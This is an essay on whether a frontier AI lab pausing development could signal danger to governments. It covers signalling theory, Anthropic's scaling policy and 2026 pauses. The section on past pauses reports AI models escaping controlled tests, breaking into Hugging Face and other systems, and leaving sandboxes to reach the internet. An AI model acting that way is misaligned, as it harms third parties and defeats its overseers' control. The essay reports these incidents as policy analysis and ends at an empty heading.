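# A unilateral AI development pause as a costly signal to governments and the public

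## The argument that a lab should stop in order to be believed

A unilateral pause in artificial intelligence (AI) development is a stop or delay in building stronger models by one company, without waiting for its competitors. The idea concerns the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These companies are known as frontier developers, or labs, and include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2023 the chief executives of all three signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have kept building stronger models since, and some critics and well-wishers have asked why none of them stops.

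Critics usually answer with the replaceability argument, that if a careful developer stops, others will build the same systems anyway. In the mild version stopping is futile, while in the harsher version it does damage, because the lead passes to firms that take fewer precautions and the careful firm can no longer study the strongest models.

Those who favour stopping reply that this counts only the effect on who builds what, and leaves out what the stop would tell everyone else. Suppose a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its place in the race because it thought its own product too dangerous. Onlookers would learn something that no press release could tell them, since a company that did not believe in the danger would hardly pay such a price. Economists call an act of this kind a costly signal. Spelled out, the reply is a chain:

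1. The pause costs the company a great deal.
2. Because of the cost, observers conclude that the company sincerely believes in the danger.
3. Because the company is well placed to know, observers come to take the danger more seriously themselves.
4. Public opinion shifts, and officials act.
5. The rules that follow bind the company's rivals too.

The argument fails if any link in the chain fails. Observers may think the company is sincere but deluded. Voters may worry while legislators do nothing, or legislators may pass a law that covers firms in only one country. The probability that the whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities of each link, given that the earlier links held. If each of five links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 33 per cent chance. At 60 per cent each, it has about an 8 per cent chance. Nobody has measured the real probabilities,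 and these figures only illustrate how quickly moderate doubts compound.

### Four ways of stopping

People use the word "pause" for acts that differ greatly in what a lab gives up. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, a November 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, mentions within a few paragraphs a delayed training run, a delay in using a model inside the company, and a hold on public releases. The table lists four acts that people often conflate when they discuss a pause.

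| Act | What stops | What goes on | Nearest case by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release hold | General access to a finished model | All development, and often access for chosen customers | Anthropic's hold on its Mythos Preview model |
| Delay to one training run | Work on one new model, for weeks or months | Research, other training, sales | Anthropic's delay to its next model |
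| Stop to all capability work | Every effort to make models stronger | Safety research, sales of existing models | None; proposals only |
| Closing the company | Everything | Nothing | None; proposals only |

A company that holds back a release loses revenue, but it can still use the finished model in-house to help build the next one. If it delays one training run, it loses some weeks of its lead. If it stops all capability work, it gives up its place at the frontier, though it can still earn revenue for a while from the models it already sells. A company that closes also loses that revenue, its staff and its standing to speak as a developer, and closing is hard to reverse.

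A lab could also pause only part of its development. Some proponents suggest that Anthropic could declare its current generation of models the last that it will pretrain. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Later improvements would then come only from post-training, which shapes how the pretrained model behaves. This would be easier on the company than a full pause, but shifting effort to post-training might make its models less trustworthy. Much post-training rewards a model for getting results, and one of the people who suggested the idea suspected that this encourages worrying behaviour more than pretraining does.

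The replaceability argument is weak against holding back a release, which doesn't give any other lab the lead, but strong against closing the lab. The actions most likely to convince onlookers are therefore also the ones where the most is lost if onlookers aren't convinced.

### The case for stopping

The most drastic proposal of 2026 came from AI safety writers who want a frontier developer, any of them, to shut down and explain that its product is dangerous, that nobody knows how to make it safe, and that the chance of human extinction is too high. They expect this to get governments' attention and to influence other developers, several of which have said that they might like to slow down but that their competitors would keep racing. A firm that stopped anyway would be some evidence that coordination is possible.

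These writers say that closing a lab probably would not produce good regulation by itself. But they think present practice, which they describe as racing ahead with some safety research on the side, is even less likely to end well, so they do not treat the low odds as a decisive objection. One critic, who doubts that a pause would help, asked a question that both camps could accept, which was whether an effective global pause would become more or less likely if Anthropic stopped improving its models tomorrow. He guessed less likely, because a company that keeps growing keeps its access to governments and its ability to attract talent.

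One drawback of closing is that the most safety-minded company could no longer do safety research. The proponents answer that the labs' safety research is doing little to reduce the risk of AI systems taking control, so the world would lose little. Anyone with a higher opinion of that research will find this answer weak, but the proponents also offer a fallback that does not depend on it. The company could spend its whole budget on safety research and on coordination between developers until the money ran out. Much of that research does not need the newest models, and for the rest, the company could bargain with rivals for access.

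A milder proposal asks Anthropic to stop capability work for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify that it has done so, and invite the other labs to join. Proponents argue that three months is too short for Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers to catch up by much, but long enough to put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They cite Anthropic's decision in the spring of 2026 to keep Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, from general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal office for information security, reacted by calling for a German AI safety institute. Proponents reason that stopping development would have a greater effect than withholding one product.

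The inference from Mythos Preview to a general pause is shakier than it looks, because Mythos Preview posed a specific danger that outsiders could check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the first weeks of Glasswing the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and critics of the three-month proposal add that large financial institutions were telling the US Treasury the same from their own experience. Officials may have responded to these vulnerabilities and hardly at all to the revenue Anthropic gave up. A pause over a general worry about losing control of future systems would give them nothing as specific to check. If the company then resumed after three months without much to show, observers might conclude that the worry had been overblown.

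A fictional news report, *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, published for April Fools' Day 2026, imagines a lab's pause prompting governments to act. In the story, Anthropic stops training new models but keeps selling its old ones, and gives no date for resuming. Its investors lose between $150 billion and $250 billion. The company's one-sentence official explanation is that its safety techniques are not yet adequate for models this capable. Within 48 hours, a bill in Congress to halt data centre construction gains eight new cosponsors, China's foreign ministry expresses concern, and five governments, including Britain's and France's, call for emergency talks on a binding international framework. An analyst in the story says that a loss this large makes it hard to believe the pause is a publicity stunt.

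Readers doubted the reaction the story describes. Thomas Kwa objected in a comment that Anthropic offers no evidence "but then everything goes bizarrely well". He wrote that if he saw the same announcement in real life, he would think the company was making an irrational decision. Another reader argued that a pause announcement has failed if it leaves the press asking why, and cited OpenAI's board as an example. In 2023 the board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a vague statement about his candour, failed to persuade anyone, and soon had to take him back. On this view, a pause would improve safety by convincing other developers that there is something to fear, which a display of moral seriousness does not do.

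Kwa then sketched a pause he could believe in. In it, Anthropic finds that its best model is dangerous, pursues goals of its own and cannot be controlled with the available methods. The company spends weeks trying every internal fix while its lead shrinks from two months to one. Next, it has the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the evidence, and it presents the findings to its rivals. Only then does its chief executive go before Congress with a draft policy. The story's author conceded that the speed of the reaction and the combination of so many favourable responses were implausible. He put the chance of adequate legislation below 50 per cent even if governments worldwide made a serious effort. He still maintained that a pause would have large effects of some kind, so nobody should speak as if it would do nothing.

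An invented story is not evidence of how the world would respond, but the exchange is useful because it shows where sympathetic readers stopped believing the story. They accepted that a $200 billion loss would prove sincerity, but doubted that this would persuade anyone the danger was real.

### The developers' case against

Anthropic once promised something close to what the proponents want. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more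 powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change with the harsher form of the replaceability argument. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

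An appendix still contains a narrower promise that Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it never obliges Anthropic to let a rival overtake it. The company will also delay if all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that their models are safe and Anthropic cannot yet make an equally strong case for its own.

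In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons that bear directly on the chain. First, its evidence of danger had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, for instance, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained unclear, partly because stronger models were available by the time such a study ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards that the old policy implied, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were probably more than any one company could achieve alone.

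The old policy also relied on signalling. Anthropic hoped to apply safeguards itself when a model crossed a threshold, then use the evidence to urge governments and other labs to act. It now reports that this produced only a little of the consensus it wanted. Proponents of a pause should take that seriously, but it is a weak test of their argument because Anthropic never stopped under the policy. It added safeguards at what it calls reasonable cost, so governments never saw the costly act on which the argument depends.

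Some who defend the change accept that a pause could, in the right circumstances, be a credible sign of danger, but they object to promising one in advance. They argue that a developer will probably decide its systems are dangerous well before it can convince anyone else, and that a fixed promise would force it to stop at that earlier point, when the signal would be wasted.

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that explicitly addresses the unilateral pause. The essay describes how much of the work of AI development the company's models already do, and argues that the world should have the option of slowing down or pausing. The pause it describes is a joint one, in which several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also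 have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects that it would take part in such a system if one existed. Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* nevertheless described the essay as urging a "unilateral slowdown", which is close to the opposite of its position.

The essay says in a single sentence that a pause by one lab is possible immediately but "accomplishes much less", because it would change who is in front and "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". The first reason repeats the replaceability argument. The second directly contradicts the signalling argument, whose proponents expect a pause to start that wider deliberation. The essay offers no evidence for or against this effect.

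Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since restated the company's opposition to a pause. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him in November 2026 calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in an essay that also announced a delay of at least six weeks to one training run. He believes AI can be built safely, and he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Outsiders would therefore have grounds to read a full stop by Anthropic as a sign that the company had changed its mind about whether safe AI is possible.

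## How a costly act can carry information

The theory behind the case for a pause comes from labour economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. Anyone can claim to be good at a job, so the claim is weak evidence. A degree may be stronger evidence, even if students learn nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to get one.

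In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y, counting effort as well as money, and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who reaches the threshold keeps 2 − y\*, which is worse than 1 if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − y\*/2, which is better than 1 if y\* is below 2. So if the threshold is between 1 and 2, all of the more productive workers will reach it and none of the less productive workers will.

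The sorting depends on education costing one group more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing however expensive education was. Spence also describes cases in which everyone gets educated and the employer still learns nothing. Suppose that half the workers belong to each group, and that the employer pays the average, 1.5, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and only 1 to anyone without. The extra pay exceeds the cost of the education for both groups, so all the workers get 0.4 units and the employer can't tell which group a worker belongs to.

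### What a lab can convey by talking

Talk can carry some information even when a false statement costs the sender no more than a true one. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver whose action affects them both. When their interests only partly align, the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare cover the extreme cases. If sender and receiver want the same thing, talk can reveal everything, and if one side's gain is the other's loss, the receiver does just as well by ignoring it.

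Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the government considers every level equally likely. The government wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger, and the lab wants the rules to be 0.1 laxer. The government can't believe an exact figure from the lab, because the lab would understate the danger. But it can believe a crude report of whether the danger is above or below 0.7. It then sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A lab that knows the danger is exactly 0.7 wants strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, so a lab has no reason to lie whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If the lab wanted rules laxer by 0.25 or more, the government couldn't believe even a crude report.

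A warning alone therefore carries some information when it comes from a company that would prefer light rules. But observers don't know whether a given AI company prefers light or strict rules. A company that expects strict rules to hurt smaller rivals more than itself has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and observers who can't tell whether a company is understating or exaggerating can't correct for it. The statement on extinction risk that three chief executives signed in 2023 had this problem.

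A sender can back up words by giving something up. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005), which builds on work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, studies senders who can destroy some of their own money as well as talk. This makes possible kinds of communication that talk alone can't support. A pause would normally come with a statement explaining what the company is afraid of, and the cost of pausing makes that statement more believable.

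### When a pause separates sincere labs from insincere ones

A pause can work like a degree if it suits a lab that believes in the danger and doesn't suit a lab that disbelieves in it. Call these labs sincere and insincere. Let C be the cost of the pause. Let R be the reward, in reputation and favourable regulation, that a lab collects if observers take its pause as sincere. Let V be the value that a sincere lab puts on the harm it expects the pause to avert. If carrying on as before counts as zero, then:

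- an insincere lab gains R − C by pausing, so it carries on if R < C;
- a sincere lab gains R + V − C by pausing, so it pauses if C < R + V.

A pause therefore separates the two kinds of lab when R < C < R + V. Both labs face the same C, whereas Spence gave his two groups different costs, but the logic is the same because V lowers the net cost only for the sincere lab.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that R is $10 billion, V is $30 billion and a pause costs $20 billion. A sincere lab that pauses gains $20 billion by its own reckoning, while an insincere lab that pauses loses $10 billion. If the reward R rises to $25 billion, an insincere lab gains $5 billion by pausing. Both kinds of lab then pause, so an observer learns nothing from a pause about which kind of lab it is, even though the pause still costs $20 billion. Spence made the same point about education, which may no longer work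 as a signal if it pays so well that everyone invests in it.

This is awkward for the signalling argument, because some of what its proponents hope to achieve also counts towards R. They want a pause to lead to rules that bind the company's rivals. Such rules may be worth money to the company, especially if they form a regulatory moat, which protects established firms because smaller or newer competitors find the rules harder to meet. The more reliably a pause produced such rules, the more reason an insincere lab would have to stage one. The share-price rise that followed Anthropic's delay in November 2026 gives some reason to suspect that the reward was larger than the cost.

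A lab can try to restore the signal by choosing a costlier act, but only if a suitable one exists. In a variant of his example, Spence lets people buy only one unit of education or three. One unit doesn't distinguish the productive workers, and three cost them more than they gain, so education can't work as a signal. Labs also have only a few options, which differ greatly in cost. If a release hold and a short delay cost less than R, while a full stop costs more than R + V, none of these acts will distinguish a sincere lab from an insincere competitor.

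V is the harm that a lab expects its own pause to avert, which may be small even if the lab thinks the danger is enormous. A lab that accepts the replaceability argument has a V close to zero and will keep building. Other labs may want to stop but be unable to afford it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes AI development as a possible collective action problem, in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices. Observers therefore can't conclude that a lab thinks AI is safe just because it keeps building.

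V also depends on how observers interpret a pause. If they dismiss every pause as marketing, a pause will avert little harm, sincere labs will see no point in pausing, and observers will never see the sincere pause that might change their minds. Spence found that an employer's mistaken beliefs can persist in much the same way, because the workers he undervalues go elsewhere and he never sees how they would have performed. An employer can at least compare the workers he does hire with his expectations and adjust. Governments have never seen a frontier developer stop completely, and if one did, they might not find out for years whether its fears were justified.

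So far, R has been the same for both labs. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a case in which the insincere party has more to gain. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state would gain more from their trust than a restrained one, because it could dominate them once it had the means. It would therefore match any up-front cost that a restrained state would accept. Likewise, if an insincere lab valued public trust more than a sincere lab valued trust and safety together, it would match any pause the sincere lab was willing to make, and the pause would not distinguish the two labs.

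### Ways of paying for a signal

A lab can also choose when, and under what conditions, it bears the cost of a signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two basic ways leaders try to make other states believe their threats and commitments. They can sink costs by paying upfront for something like a troop mobilisation, whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by arranging for their own public to punish them if they go back on their word. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s, when the United States was trying to make its threats to fight for its global interests believable.

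In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that Fearon's distinction combines two separate questions: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The possible answers give four kinds of cost. Fearon's list leaves out instalment costs, which the sender incurs later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can partly or fully recover by keeping its word.

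Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The table lists some of their examples beside forms each cost could take in a pause.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | Possible form in a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever follows | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | Revenue and lead already lost |
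| Tied hands | Later, only after breaking its word | Public commitments to test AI models | A public promise not to resume until named conditions hold |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever follows | Continuing verification of AI systems | A further loss of position with every month |
| Reducible cost | Now, but recoverable | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily | A deposit that the lab gets back if it keeps to its terms |

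The CSET report uses Anthropic as its example of a company that gave something up for credibility. In 2022 Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The report, as quoted by The Decoder, credits Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. It classes Anthropic's potential lost sales as an instalment cost, since the company would bear them over time and could not recover them. Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the report came out, and its criticism of OpenAI led to a confrontation between her and Sam Altman.

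The Claude delay was only a release hold, and it had serious weaknesses as a signal. Dario Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of it, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That would be a very large loss, but nobody can verify that the delay caused it, because Anthropic might have lost the consumer market anyway. The public also can't learn anything from a company holding back an unknown product until the company talks about it, and by then the company has an interest in how the story sounds.

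Even when everyone can see a cost, they may judge it differently. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An official may be impressed that a lab gave up several billion dollars in sales, while an investor who compares that sum with the company's valuation may regard it as a modest marketing expense.

Sunk costs are evidence of what a lab believed when it incurred them, but they don't commit it to anything. After six weeks of delay, the lab has the same reasons to resume as it would if the delay had cost nothing. An open-ended pause consists largely of instalments, and Quek notes that instalments create a separate problem if the sender can stop paying. A lab can end its pause at any time, so observers will discount the months still to come unless something binds the lab to continue.

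A developer could bind itself with a promise. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a detailed example of an "if-then commitment", in which a developer says in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, in this case guiding a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause had this form, but it bound the company only loosely. Anthropic was free to rewrite its own policy, judged the criticism bearable, and withdrew the promise in February 2026. Patell and Guest add that intentions may change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things. A promise that was sincere when made may therefore be a poor guide to what the company does two years later.

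A financial deposit would make a pause more binding. Patell and Guest discuss having a state place assets in escrow that it would get back only if it kept its commitment. A lab could similarly give cash or shares to an outside trustee and publish its conditions for ending the pause. Patell and Guest concede that such arrangements are largely untried as a way of showing restraint.

Some experimental evidence also favours reducible costs. In 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and to rate from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10, and the difference between the first two could easily be chance. Tied hands and instalments also did no better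 at 2 than at 0. Reducible costs were the exception, with ratings that rose from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95. The countries were imaginary and the costs were bare numbers, so the result may not carry over to companies. The ratings also measure whether people expect a sender to keep its word, not whether they think the sender is right. Still, the result gives a lab little reason to expect that a short, low-cost pause will make it more credible.

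Real acts usually mix these kinds of cost and also have practical effects. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilising troops costs money but also improves a country's chances if war comes. In his model, this makes bluffing possible, whereas nobody bluffs in models with only sunk costs or only tied hands. A pause similarly frees engineers and chips for other products and gives a company time to fix a model that was not working well. Observers who know this will wonder whether the company had ordinary business reasons to stop.

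### From the lab's belief to the danger

In practice, a pause won't perfectly separate sincere labs from insincere ones. Some sincere labs will carry on because they can't afford to stop, and some insincere ones will announce a pause because their next model is late anyway. Observers therefore have to estimate how likely it is that a lab that pauses believes in the danger, and then how likely it is that the danger is real given that belief. The figures that follow are illustrative.

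Suppose observers initially see a 20 per cent chance of grave danger. A lab has a 70 per cent chance of believing in the danger if it is real and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. The lab then has a 40 per cent chance of pausing if it believes in the danger and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't.

Before any pause, the probability that the lab believes in the danger is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. After a pause it is

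(0.38 × 0.4) / (0.38 × 0.4 + 0.62 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83.

The pause is thus strong evidence of sincerity. But the lab could be sincere and wrong. If the lab does believe, the probability of danger is (0.2 × 0.7) / 0.38 ≈ 0.37. If it doesn't, the probability is (0.2 × 0.3) / 0.62 ≈ 0.10. Observers who are 83 per cent sure that the lab believes should weight these two figures accordingly:

0.83 × 0.37 + 0.17 × 0.10 ≈ 0.32.

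Their estimate of the danger has risen from 20 per cent to about 32 per cent. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects that result.

| Assumption | Estimate of danger after a pause |
|---|---|
| As above | 32% |
| Unbelieving labs pause with probability 30% | 22% |
| Unbelieving labs never pause | 37% |
| The lab believes with probability 90% if the danger is real, 10% if not | 52% |
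| The lab believes with probability 90% if the danger is real, 70% if not | 24% |

If unbelieving labs often pause, because the reward is high or they lose little by pausing, observers learn almost nothing from a pause. If pausing is so damaging to a lab that no unbelieving lab would ever attempt it, observers can be certain that the lab is sincere, and their estimate reaches about 37 per cent. Greater damage can't raise it further, because the only remaining doubt is about the lab's judgement. Better judgement raises the estimate far more, to 52 per cent, even though some unbelieving labs still pause. The last row could describe a company whose founders feared AI before they had trained any models. Observers might learn very little from its pause, even if it were entirely sincere, because the company would probably have been afraid in any case.

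The effect of a pause also depends on the official's initial estimate of the danger. An official who starts at 2 per cent, and who judges the lab's reliability as in the first row, can't rationally end above 5 per cent from the pause alone. A pause therefore moves estimates by the fewest percentage points among the people a lab most needs to persuade. On the same assumptions, an official who starts at 20 per cent lowers that estimate only slightly, to about 17 per cent, if the lab carries on.

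A costly pause can show what the lab believes. How likely that belief is to be true depends on how reliable the lab's judgement is and what evidence it has. If a second lab independently reached the same belief, the 37 per cent ceiling would rise to about 58 per cent, but labs that read the same research and run similar tests are not really independent.

Evidence that outsiders can check overcomes this limit more reliably. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The software flaws that Mythos Preview found were evidence of this kind, since engineers could confirm them without judging whether Anthropic was sincere.

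## What pausing has cost AI companies so far

Between August and early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their model development several times. Each time, the company cited safety or security and continued most of its work. Several of these interruptions affected reinforcement learning (RL), a part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results.

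| Step | Announced | Trigger | Length | What went on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts RL on its latest models meant for release | 18 August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face; signs that its Astra model was highly capable at cyberattacks | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Resumed |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned RL run | 18 August | The same | Until 28 August | The same | Resumed |
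| Anthropic halts its higher-risk RL environments | 31 August | Its models' unauthorised access to outside systems | Several weeks | Other training, product releases | Mostly resumed by the announcement |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models | September | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Security testing | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Its researchers' safety concerns | Open-ended | Development, after 1 October | No end date given |
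| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | 30 November | No incident; a higher safety standard | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale research, sales | Still running in early December |
| Anthropic withholds some frontier models from general release | 30 November | Safeguards against misuse not yet good enough | Open-ended | Development | Still in force in early December |

### OpenAI's pauses

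In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes how they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and of four other services. On 7 August OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had voluntarily informed the administration.

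OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said that straight after the break-in it had stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let each kind of work resume once that work met new security rules. The two-week RL pause gave engineers time to strengthen the training environments and extend the monitoring. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. By 1 September it considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

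These pauses are weak evidence of what OpenAI believes about catastrophic risk. Its agents had just broken into other companies' computers. Almost any firm would pause to fix the problem after that, if only to avoid lawsuits and a second break-in, so a lab that was insincere about catastrophic risk would probably have paused too.

The September pause also followed an accident, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI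 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. During the pause, it also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers about unauthorised behaviour.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's summer pause had a similar cause. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company then paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most RL had resumed when the post appeared, but some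 environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Anthropic has some alignment problems* that the RL pause was plausibly much more expensive than the pause in testing. He added that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had done anything like the broad, lasting stop that campaigners demand. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, at about the same time, but Mowshowitz was fairly sure that it had finished training some time before, so its release would be consistent with a pause.

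The August post also describes steps Anthropic took in the spring, before any of the incidents. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, because it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These steps may have been expensive, but they can't have signalled anything to outsiders before August if that was when outsiders first heard of them.

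In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the six-week delay announced on 30 November as one of several first steps towards rules that he wants governments to impose on the whole industry. He wrote that Anthropic had acted proactively, not in response to an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

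Anthropic announced several other measures with the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that the company has put off general release of some frontier models until it can detect and prevent misuse more reliably. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this waiting period as experimental. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and it doesn't apply to safety research.

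No accident forced the November delay, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than the August pause is of what OpenAI believes. But it gave outsiders no new evidence of danger. In the same essay, Amodei again called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His confidence that AI can be built safely discourages the alarm that proponents of a pause hope to cause.

### The cost in progress

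Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure for what its pauses cost. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". Published trends in AI progress allow a rough estimate.

METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length doubles roughly every four months (122 days). At that rate, a lab that lost six weeks of progress would forgo 27 per cent growth in task length (2^(42/122) ≈ 1.27). If its next model would have managed 40-hour tasks by a given date, it would instead manage tasks of about 31 hours.

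The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, on which the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, it rises by 1.6 to 1.7 points in six weeks. The next table applies both trends to pauses of different lengths.

| Time lost | Example | Growth in task length forgone | Points on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's September pause | 6% | 0.4 |
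| 2 weeks | OpenAI's August RL pause | 8% | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's pretraining delay | 27% | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| 3 months | The proposed three-month stop | 68% | 3.5 to 3.7 |
| 1 year | A long stop to all capability work | 700% | 14 to 15 |

These figures assume that all progress stops throughout a pause, so they probably overstate the losses from the pauses that took place. Anthropic's researchers can use the six weeks to improve training methods on smaller models, and the company may recover some of the time once the large run begins. On the other hand, a week of work now produces more than it used to. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that pace, a six-week pause now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week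 pause would have in 2025.

Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between competitors. He writes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. OpenAI also lost time. Its two RL pauses add up to 25 days, and RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's delay. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its main rival, but a lab that stopped while its rivals were working at full speed would lose more.

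### The cost in money, staff and computing

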